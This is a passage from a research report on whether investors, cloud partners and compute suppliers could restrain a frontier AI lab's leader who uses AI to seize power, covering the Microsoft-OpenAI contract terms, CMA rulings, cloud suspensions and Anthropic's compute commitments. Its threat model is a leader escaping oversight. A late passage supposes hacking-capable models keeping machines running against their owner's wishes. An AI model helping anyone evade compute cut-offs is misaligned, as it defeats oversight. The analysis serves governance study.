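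The labs also had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Staff called this circular spending, because the investment returns to the investor as revenue. According to public reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. Those commitments have since grown much larger. One cloud company reasoned that it would recover its construction costs even if its partner ran out of money, since it could use the capacity itself or rent it to others. A company in that position has less to lose from a quarrel with the lab.

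Cloud partners received a lot of confidential information in return. Depending on the partnership, it included model specifications, development methods, customer numbers and weekly revenue. At least one contract allowed the companies to exchange employees, who could spend most of their time working with the other company. One cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. This access helps a backer plan data centres and compete with the lab, but staff described no right for a backer to know who inside a lab could command its strongest models.

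Two of the five FTC commissioners dissented from the study's chapter on how the partnerships might affect competition. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Andrew Ferguson joined, accepted that the study improved public knowledge and left no doubt about how much the three cloud companies shape the development of AI. Her dissent therefore gives little reason to doubt the study's findings about the contracts.

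Holyoak also suggested that the FTC might examine whether contracts between technology companies contain design requirements that restrict free speech. Anyone who wants backers to police labs has to address this concern, because a loosely drafted term that let Microsoft intervene when OpenAI behaved dangerously could also let Microsoft impose its own politics on ChatGPT.

The study came out on 17 January 2025. Four days later, Microsoft announced new terms with OpenAI, and the study's account of Microsoft's rights began to go out of date.

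### How Microsoft's rights over OpenAI shrank

Microsoft and OpenAI signed their first agreements in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, and replaced them in 2021 and again in January 2023. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes the terms, though the CMA deleted many passages at the companies' request. Until 2023 Microsoft had the right to appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. It never used the right, and the 2023 agreements left it out.

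Microsoft's power under the 2023 agreements came mainly from being OpenAI's supplier and licensee. OpenAI had to get all its compute from Microsoft and host its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the right to use it too, and the two companies shared revenue from it. Microsoft's vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

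The licence excluded certain technology, including technology related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most human work at least as well as people can. OpenAI kept exclusive rights to the excluded technology and decided when it had reached AGI. People usually call this the AGI clause. The CMA's account and the companies' own announcements show that the clause limited Microsoft's rights, although heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* describes it as Microsoft's right to terminate the agreement.

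The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with its largest backer was meant to stop a commercial investor from owning the most powerful AI. It could also have helped a chief executive escape the backer's control. With the support of OpenAI's board, the chief executive could have declared AGI and shut the backer out of the company's strongest models.

The terms loosened in January 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that its access to OpenAI's technology, the revenue sharing and Azure's exclusive rights to OpenAI's API (the interface that lets other companies' software use its models) would continue until 2030. For new compute, however, Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal. It also let OpenAI build capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training, which allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX.

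Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement as part of OpenAI's reorganisation on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion and said that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until that verification. Its licence to models and products would run to 2032 and include models developed after AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on compute, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

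The October terms also covered what OpenAI called research IP, the confidential methods behind its models. Microsoft would have access to it until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI's examples of research IP included models intended only for internal use. A leader who kept the strongest model in-house would therefore still have had to give Microsoft some access to it, at least on paper. Rights over sales or cloud hosting could not have secured that access.

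On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract again and each published the same list of terms (OpenAI, 2026), which did not mention AGI or an expert panel. Under these terms, payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reads this as the end of the AGI clause.

| Subject | January 2023 | October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
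|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute | Microsoft only (first refusal on new capacity from January 2025) | OpenAI may buy elsewhere; commits to a further $250bn of Azure | Microsoft is "primary cloud partner" |
| Where OpenAI can sell its models | Azure only | API on Azure only until AGI; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, with AGI left out | Exclusive until AGI; runs to 2032 and includes later models | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
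| Microsoft's access to research methods | Details not public | Until 2030 or verified AGI | Not mentioned |
| Revenue sharing | Both ways | Until verified AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to the expert panel | No role in the announced terms |

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Microsoft gave up the contract terms that had let it block OpenAI. It no longer has the right to insist on supplying OpenAI's compute, to match a rival's offer or to keep OpenAI's models off other clouds. It kept its shares, an income from OpenAI and a licence to its technology. OpenAI's products must still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. This term affects the timing of a public release but gives Microsoft no control over a model that OpenAI never sells.

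Neither company said in April whether Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's research methods and internal models. If that access ended, OpenAI can now keep a model from Microsoft by not turning it into a product. If it survived, it is probably Microsoft's most valuable right for restraining a leader, because it covers the models a leader would be most likely to hoard.

Microsoft had commercial reasons to accept these changes. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, and its own share of OpenAI's revenue, which heise puts at 20%, no longer depends on what anyone decides about AGI. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thinks Microsoft is reducing its exposure to OpenAI as it works more closely with Anthropic. Microsoft has less need for a veto over OpenAI if it can also sell other labs' models.

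### What happened when backers used their rights

The CMA found evidence in internal documents from Microsoft and OpenAI that Microsoft's consent rights had affected OpenAI's plans. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another software company, whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration never happened, and the other company built its own product on OpenAI's API. Apple also approached OpenAI in that period about putting ChatGPT features into Apple devices. That deal went ahead, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

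The CMA redacted the passages that would show exactly what Microsoft said or threatened, so it is hard to know how much Microsoft's objections mattered in the first case. Both cases involved partnerships with outside companies, where a contract right has the best chance of working. The CMA also found that OpenAI developed models on its own and launched products aimed at Microsoft's customers, such as ChatGPT Enterprise.

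Microsoft's licence may have helped to stop an OpenAI acquisition, though Microsoft isn't known to have vetoed it. In spring 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion. According to press reports, the two companies were reluctant to let Windsurf's technology pass to Microsoft under the licence, because Microsoft sells a competing tool, GitHub Copilot. The deal lapsed in July. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a licence to its technology.

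Other obstacles may have contributed, so Windsurf is weak evidence that a licence can block an acquisition, but it does show how one could. A broad licence makes any purchase less attractive to the lab because the backer benefits from whatever the lab buys. The same licence would not have stopped OpenAI from building its own coding tool.

When Amazon promised its investment in OpenAI in February 2026, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's cloud also became the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. OpenAI's October 2025 contract with Microsoft, which was still in force, reserved API products for Azure but let OpenAI offer other products anywhere. The outcome of a dispute would probably have depended on whether Frontier was an API product. Foley reports that Microsoft "made some noises about disputing"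 the deal but took no legal action. Two months later, Microsoft agreed to give up the exclusivity.

Microsoft had a lot to lose from a lawsuit. It owned roughly a quarter of OpenAI, and it had recently disclosed a $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, of which 45%, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. It may also have had a weak case, or used the threat of a lawsuit to get better terms in April. Whatever the reason, Microsoft's contract did not stop OpenAI from making a very large deal with Microsoft's main cloud rival.

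### The UK regulator's reading of this influence

Such rights can be graded by the three levels of control that the CMA distinguishes under British merger law. A company with material influence can affect another company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. A company with de facto control can determine that policy, and one with a controlling interest also has legal control. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction.

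When the CMA assesses whether a backer has material influence over a company, it considers supply contracts and finance as well as votes and board seats. In its AI cases, it has asked whether a lab depends so heavily on a partner for compute or distribution that the partner can sway the lab's commercial decisions. A backer could therefore have material influence without any votes.

After Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suspected that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had grown into control, and it opened an inquiry. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but didn't control OpenAI's commercial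 policy. It noted that OpenAI had found new investors, obtained compute elsewhere and made deals that didn't suit Microsoft. Because the level of control hadn't changed, the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Its September 2024 decision, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), put the deal outside its jurisdiction because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together supplied less than 25% of any relevant product there. Competition Intelligence (2024), a blog that reproduces part of the reasoning, shows that the CMA thought consultation and advice rights could in principle contribute to material influence.

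In November 2024, the CMA also cleared Google's partnership with Anthropic without a full investigation, after concluding that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It published the full decision that December on its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) page.

These decisions are useful because the regulator had access to private documents and no stake in any of the companies. But it was assessing competition, and Microsoft could have enough influence to steer OpenAI away from a rival's product and still be unable to stop Altman from misusing a model. The Microsoft finding also relied partly on compute and licensing terms that Microsoft has since given up, so the regulator would probably find less influence today if it applied the same test.

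### Whether any clause covers dangerous conduct

Nearly all the known triggers are commercial, such as a sale of the company, a new supplier or a product on a rival's cloud. A few of the October 2025 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI resemble safety provisions. One attached "appropriate safety guardrails" to Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI. Another set compute thresholds for models that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI. As OpenAI described them, both terms apply to Microsoft's use of the technology, so they restrain Microsoft more than OpenAI.

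The October terms also let OpenAI publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria". Those criteria might have been meant for safety or to protect sales of the stronger models. Either way, they restrict giving technology away, which a leader seeking dominance would not want to do.

The Deployment Safety Board, on which Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed major model releases, was the closest thing to a shared safety check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed the search engine contained an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed that the test had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

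In that case the backer bypassed the check and apparently suffered no penalty under the contract. A joint board can still be useful, since it gives people at two companies a reason to ask about a model before its release. But this board reviewed deployments, so a leader who used a model only inside OpenAI might never have had to submit it for review. Neither company mentioned the board when they announced their terms in October 2025 and April 2026.

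No published investment or licensing term lets a backer act because a lab's leader is using AI to gain power. Cloud companies' ordinary service terms are a partial exception, because they commonly allow suspension for unlawful or harmful use. The investment and licensing contracts are mostly secret, and the CMA redacted the description of at least one special right that Microsoft held under the 2023 agreements, so an unpublished clause about a leader's use of AI to gain power could exist.

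A clause against this danger would need a trigger that an outsider could verify, such as a lab giving a model to its chief executive while withholding it from its safety staff. It would also need to give the backer a way to check whether this had happened, since the leader would be very unlikely to report it.

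## Whether a cloud partner can cut off computing power

Most of the machines that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models belong to other companies, so a cloud partner with no votes and no useful consent right might still restrain a lab's leader by switching off its machines. A lab can't train or run models without compute, so a complete cut-off would take effect at once, whereas a lawsuit or a fight over board seats can take months. But the partner needs lawful grounds, and a lab with several suppliers can keep using the others.

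### The steps of a cut-off

The usual legal ground for cutting off a customer is a breach of contract, such as not paying bills or breaking the provider's rules on acceptable use. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. A lab that spends billions negotiates its own contract, which may narrow that right. Some contracts let either side leave without giving a reason. A court order or government sanctions could also force a partner to stop providing computing power, regardless of the contract.

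Cloud companies commonly reserve the right to suspend a dangerous customer immediately, but when a customer breaks a less serious term, they give notice and some time, often 30 days, to fix the breach. This notice period protects an honest lab from a hasty or self-interested supplier, but it would also give a lab's leader time to prepare for a cutoff.

The operator can cut off a lab's computing power with fairly little technical difficulty by revoking the lab's passwords and keys, shutting down its virtual machines, disconnecting it from the network or cutting the power. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models to their own customers, who would also lose service if the partner stopped everything. A partner might prefer to suspend only the machines that the lab uses for training and internal work.

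A lab that was cut off could sue, move its work or rely more on its other suppliers. It can copy a trained model's weights to another data centre quickly, because they take up little storage by a cloud company's standards. Finding spare chips to serve millions of customers is harder, and few companies have the tens of thousands of linked chips that a large training run needs. A cut-off would therefore delay a leader who still needed a better model much more than one who already had the model he wanted.

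A partial cut-off might not affect the leader's own projects. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. On those figures, if Anthropic lost a quarter of its compute, it could turn customers away and keep its research running. It would lose most of its revenue, but a leader close to escaping control might accept that.

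### When cloud companies have suspended customers

Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It had complained to Parler for weeks about posts inciting violence. It suspended Parler's account on the night of 10 January, a day after giving notice. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler came back online with a new host in mid-February, about five weeks after the suspension.

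Amazon cut off Parler with about a day's notice and won the first court ruling. But Parler contributed almost nothing to Amazon's profits and needed only ordinary servers. Amazon would find it much harder to give up a frontier lab, and the lab would have more trouble replacing the lost computing power, although it would probably already have other suppliers.

Microsoft moved more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened an inquiry, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services. By then, according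 to the *Guardian*, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands.

Smith said Microsoft had examined its own business records but not the customer's data, out of respect for the customer's privacy. He credited the journalists with information Microsoft could not have obtained itself. A cloud partner would have the same difficulty with a lab, because it can measure how much compute the lab uses but promises not to look at the lab's work.

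Customers sometimes get their service back after a cloud provider cuts them off. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its service within days. No cloud partner is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab's compute because of its leader's actions.

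### What the labs' contracts allow

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. It can get out of this commitment only if Amazon commits a material breach. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

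These terms cover termination, which ends a contract for good. If breaking the acceptable-use rules counts as a serious breach, a partner might also be able to terminate over misuse. Anthropic would first have a chance to correct the breach, though, and a leader could promise to stop while continuing elsewhere. Suspension would be more useful to a partner that suspected danger and wanted time to investigate, but the published terms don't establish when Amazon, Google or Microsoft could suspend Anthropic.

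SpaceX can end its agreements with Anthropic much more easily. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's Nvidia chips under two agreements that run into 2029. The first agreement's lock-in ends in January 2027 and the second's in March. After that, either company can leave on 90 days' written notice without giving a reason, so the first agreement could end in April 2027 and the second in late May or June.

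*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what each company had told regulators about this deal. In May 2026 Musk described it as a 180-day lease followed by a 90-day notice period, and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. When staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether SpaceX should publish the contracts, its lawyers replied that the company didn't depend on them. They argued that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX did not file the contracts, so any suspension clause in them remains private.

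sensemaker, in *Anthropic's compute week*, refers to a "reclaim clause" in the deal. That might be a right to take the chips back sooner, but the terms that Cape Fear Advisors quote from the two companies' filings contain only the lock-in and the notice period. An unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts in November had Anthropic leaving the deal by mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae, which knew of no cancellation notice by 17 November.

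OpenAI's suppliers have published even less about their right to stop supplying it, while OpenAI's duty to pay them is much better documented. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, described most of its contracts in its 2025 prospectus as take-or-pay, which works like Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments. Oracle's quarterly filings give the total value of its unfilled orders but not each contract's exit terms. American securities rules also let companies file contracts with confidential terms blacked out if they consider those terms immaterial.

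### Hold-up, and who is exposed to it

A partner with the right to leave may still be unable to afford it. Economists use the term hold-up for pressure that one party can put on another once the other has made investments that are costly to move. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained it in 1978 with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use the press. After the owner has installed it, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can now threaten to leave unless the price falls, and the owner does better to accept anything above $3,500 than to lose the business. The owner's exposure is the difference:

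$5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day

A data centre's owner can make the same calculation by subtracting what the next tenant would pay from what the lab pays. The lab stands to lose the extra money it would spend on a replacement, plus the revenue and research time lost during the move. Both companies can walk away with little loss until they sign a contract. After that, the one with less to lose has more bargaining power.

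Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out in 1986 that no contract can provide for every event, so somebody has to decide what happens to an asset when the contract gives no answer. They called this power residual rights of control and argued that it belongs to the owner. A compute contract is unlikely to cover a leader's bid for dominance. On this theory, the company that owns and runs the machines would then have an advantage, though the lab's right to use them under a lease may limit that advantage.

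A lab that tunes its software for one supplier's chips can't easily switch to another's. Code written for Amazon's Trainium chips needs work before it runs well on Google's TPUs or Nvidia's processors. Anthropic has made switching easier with software that spreads its work over Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. That makes a threat from any one supplier less serious. But the software doesn't give Anthropic spare chips, and the company told investors that its customers consistently want more compute than it has.

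Suppliers also invest in capacity for a single customer. Amazon dedicates its Rainier data-centre campus to Anthropic. Nscale, a British data-centre company, has a $45 billion deal with Anthropic that makes up nearly nine-tenths of its $51 billion in contracted revenue, based on figures in The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Nscale could hardly threaten to cut Anthropic off, because it would lose most of that revenue.

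Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, has guaranteed some of Anthropic's lease payments. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that Broadcom and Google take on part of the risk in such deals so that lenders will fund them more cheaply. If a cut-off ruined Anthropic, the companies that guaranteed its payments would therefore lose money too.

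A supplier risks less by cutting off a lab if other customers want its chips. While compute is scarce, SpaceX can probably find another customer for its Nvidia chips, as it told the SEC. TPUs are riskier to rent out again because fewer companies can use them, a credit analyst points out in the same UA.News article. Amazon had a similar problem with Trainium, but OpenAI has now agreed to use large amounts of it, so Amazon has another customer for chips that Anthropic gives up. A glut of compute would weaken every supplier's position, because a supplier with empty data centres can't easily drop its best customer.

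Non-cancellable commitments give suppliers another reason to keep providing computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver the capacity. A partner that cut off access without good legal grounds would lose that income and might owe damages.

In a hold-up, a supplier normally wants a better price and can drop its threat once it gets one. Restraining a lab's leader is harder because he may refuse to give in, and the cloud partner would then have to carry out its threat. He won't fear the threat much if he knows that carrying it out would cost the partner tens of billions.

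### What Anthropic would lose with each supplier

About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. Some of the remaining payments run to 2045. The table below lists the largest published commitments. Its last column is an estimate of the damage, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its work each supplier handles.

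| Supplier | Commitment (November 2026) | What losing it would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2bn of leased equipment, tied to TPU capacity | Slow Anthropic's growth from 2027, when deliveries under the $63bn financing should start |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | Take away TPU capacity that few other companies can replace, and a sales channel |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Cause a sharp shortage within months; Anthropic could move the work to other Nvidia chips if it found any |
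| Amazon | At least $110bn | Take away its main cloud provider, the Rainier campus and a sales channel |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2bn | Do less damage to research, but close off sales through Azure |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Mostly remove capacity that Nscale has yet to build |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Mostly remove capacity that Lambda has yet to build |

These totals are a poor guide to capacity because they cover different periods. Amazon's $110 billion covers ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. SpaceX's total is only slightly larger but covers about three years. Once SpaceX delivers everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Based on price alone, SpaceX would seem to supply more than three times as much compute as Amazon.

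Anthropic's rentals from SpaceX almost certainly don't show that it could replace Amazon. In a 2026 announcement republished by GIC, Anthropic called Amazon its primary cloud provider and said their new agreement covers up to five gigawatts of capacity. Colossus 1, the first SpaceX site Anthropic rented, has a little over 300 megawatts, and Anthropic now rents chips at a second SpaceX site too. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's five gigawatts is a maximum that will take years to build and the $110 billion is a minimum. Anthropic also pays significantly more for short-term compute than for comparable compute under its long contracts, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

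SpaceX is still an important supplier to Anthropic in the short run. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5.0 billion in the same quarter. If these are mostly the same payments, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter but provided a smaller share of Anthropic's capacity. From early 2027, SpaceX, which has the easiest legal exit of Anthropic's suppliers, could do a lot of damage by leaving with 90 days' notice.

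Cutting off Anthropic's computing power would be a hard decision for SpaceX. Kutgun Maral, an analyst at Evercore ISI, calculates that Anthropic's payments will equal 25% to 28% of SpaceX's expected revenue in the first quarter of 2027, according to *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*. SpaceX would have to find another customer for the chips or use them for its own models.

No single supplier in the table could shut Anthropic down. Amazon and Google together might come close, because they supply both chips and customers. Sales through their clouds and Microsoft's brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Mint. Even if both cut it off, Anthropic could run its strongest model for a small group of insiders on its remaining chips.

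A partner can also put pressure on a lab without breaking any contract, by declining to sell it more computing capacity. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), citing a leaked draft of the prospectus, reports that cloud companies have increasingly treated Anthropic as a competitor and that it has struggled to get enough capacity from them. Refusing new capacity would slow a leader over months or years.

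Anthropic is trying to escape this pressure through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies power and operate. By 30 June 2026 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic still won't own most of the machines, but separate companies will hold the chips, the buildings and the power supply, and many will depend on its rent. These companies have less reason than a rival cloud company to act against Anthropic, and they probably know less about what it is doing.

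According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the 2 November filing, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments could still fall through, because a party can terminate the agreement or the supplier must first secure finance, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027. If those projects fail, the company will depend on Amazon, Google and SpaceX for longer than it plans.

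### How OpenAI spread its work over many clouds

Until January 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and could have stopped almost all of OpenAI's work. OpenAI then began to build data centers with Oracle and rent computing power from CoreWeave, and it added Google's cloud later that year. Its contracts with CoreWeave reached $22.4 billion by September, and in November it agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon over seven years. It also continued to use Microsoft's cloud.

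*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle over roughly five years. At the end of November, Oracle's total backlog of signed but undelivered orders was $523 billion. If that included the full $300 billion, OpenAI accounted for about 57% of it. A month later, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog.

Microsoft makes large profits from other products and can use spare data centres itself. Oracle is smaller and has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI. If Oracle stopped supplying OpenAI, it would still have to repay its lenders while it looked for new tenants. OpenAI may therefore have more power over Oracle than Oracle has over OpenAI, at least until the data centres are finished and other labs can bid for them.

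OpenAI's independence from Microsoft has limits. OpenAI is developing its own chip with Broadcom, but Broadcom won't finance production until Microsoft agrees to buy about 40% of the chips, according to The Information. Microsoft could delay the project by refusing, although OpenAI could look for another buyer. A delay would affect OpenAI's computing power in future years but not the machines it already uses.

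### Labs that own their data centres

Google DeepMind doesn't rely on an outside cloud provider, so only Alphabet's own staff and its electricity suppliers could switch off its models. SpaceX is in the same position. Meta mostly is too, though it rents some computing capacity, including up to $14.2 billion worth from CoreWeave under a deal announced in September 2025.

SpaceX and Meta still need new Nvidia chips. Nvidia could refuse to sell them more, which would gradually weaken a leader as rivals bought newer hardware. It couldn't easily disable the chips it has already sold. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any. A government could cut the power or seize a site, but that wouldn't be restraint by a backer.

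Musk is in an unusual position because SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing power and also has an AI division that competes with it. In February 2026, three months before the two companies announced their deal, he called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil." From early 2027, he can give notice to end the deal for any reason. No outside provider can do the same to him. If Musk did cut Anthropic off, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether he was restraining a dangerous rival or helping his own lab.

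### Whether replacing staff with AI deepens the dependence

AI workers may free a leader from relying on employees, but they cannot work without computing power. Human engineers who lost access to a data centre could still plan, write and call other suppliers. The more work a lab gives to AI, the more of its work a cloud partner could halt at once.

Anthropic has already moved some way in this direction. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. By thezvi's count from the prospectus, the company still had about 5,300 employees at the end of that month. Writing most of the code is also different from deciding what to build, so the 90% figure doesn't show that Anthropic could operate without its staff.

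AI could also make a cut-off easier to survive. Rewriting software to run on another supplier's chips is expensive mainly because skilled engineers are scarce, and capable coding models would make it cheaper. A lab might need only a small part of its compute to run the AI workers that matter most to its leader, and it could spread them over several suppliers in advance. Models that are good at hacking might even help keep machines running against their owner's wishes. On balance, replacing staff with AI probably makes a lab more vulnerable to losing all its compute but less vulnerable to losing one supplier.

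### Compute providers as a regulatory checkpoint

Some researchers want governments to require cloud companies to watch for dangerous AI projects. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that compute providers protect AI systems from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing and enforce the rules by restricting access. Without reading a customer's code, a provider can often use its ordinary billing and technical data to estimate how much compute the customer is using and whether it is training a model.

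Such a duty would solve part of the legal problem. A cloud partner that suspended a lab under a statute would have a better defence against a claim for damages than a partner that relied on an ambiguous contract. If the duty applied to every provider, the lab couldn't move to a less careful one. But the duty would also give cloud companies more power over labs they compete with. A government that controlled access to computing power could misuse that control too, especially if its leaders were working with a lab to escape the courts.

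In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule had not taken effect when President Trump revoked the order behind its AI provisions a year later. California's bill SB 1047 went further and would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's resources promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, places its safety duties on the developers of frontier models, as the European Union's AI Act does with general-purpose models. Heim and colleagues' proposal therefore remains largely unadopted. It would also need an addition to deal with a lab's leader, because billing data can reveal a huge training run but not whether the model from an approved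 run will serve the public or one executive.

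## Whether withholding money would bite

A backer with no votes, no useful contract rights and no machines to switch off can still refuse to put in more money. The refusal restrains a lab only if the lab needs the money soon and can't get it from someone else. The leader of a lab with two years of cash can ignore an angry investor for about that long. If other investors are waiting to buy shares, the refusal may have little effect.

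### Why success weakens investors

In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published a model of when an investor should control a company. A founder has a project but no money. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also values things that bring the investor nothing, such as independence or a personal vision. Later, someone will have to make a big decision that nobody can describe well enough in advance to write into the contract, so the contract can only specify who will make it.

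In a hypothetical example, a project costs the investor $110 million and is equally likely to go well or badly. Once it is clear which, whoever has control either continues the project or sells it off. The investor receives all the money it brings in, and continuing is worth $60 million to the founder personally.

| How the project goes | Investor's return from pressing on | Investor's return from selling up |
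|---|---|---|
| Well | $150m | $160m |
| Badly | $20m | $100m |

If the project goes well, pressing on is better overall, because $150 million plus the founder's $60 million exceeds the $160 million from selling. An investor with control would still sell, because $160 million is more than the $150 million the investor would get by pressing on. If the project goes badly, selling is better overall ($100 million against $80 million), but a founder with control would press on unless the investor paid him at least $60 million to stop, which would leave the investor with at most $40 million.

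A founder who always had control couldn't raise the money, because the investor would expect no more than $95 million back (the average of $150 million and $40 million). An investor who always had control would expect $130 million, but would sell a successful project. The solution is to let the founder keep control if the project goes well and give it to the investor if it goes badly. The investor then expects $125 million, which covers the cost, and whoever has control makes the better choice in both cases.

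Economists call this contingent control. An ordinary loan works similarly. The borrower runs the company while it keeps up its payments, and the lenders gain power if it stops. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found the same pattern in the contracts for 213 venture capital investments. Investors often got full control of companies that did badly and gave up most of their control rights in companies that did very well.

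Investors have the least power over a leader whose company is succeeding. This makes them less likely to stop a bid for dominance, because the leader best placed to make one has the strongest models, and strong models usually attract customers and money. But a lab with excellent models can still lose a lot of money, since it pays for training long before it earns anything from the result. Investors have their best chance of restraining a capable lab while it is running those losses.

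No published term at Anthropic or OpenAI lets investors take control of the board after poor results. Anthropic's founders lose control if too few of them remain, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, regardless of how either company performs. Anthropic's lenders would gain power if it defaulted, and thezvi notes that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Shareholders would have to bargain for control when a lab next needed their money, so their leverage depends heavily on when that will be.

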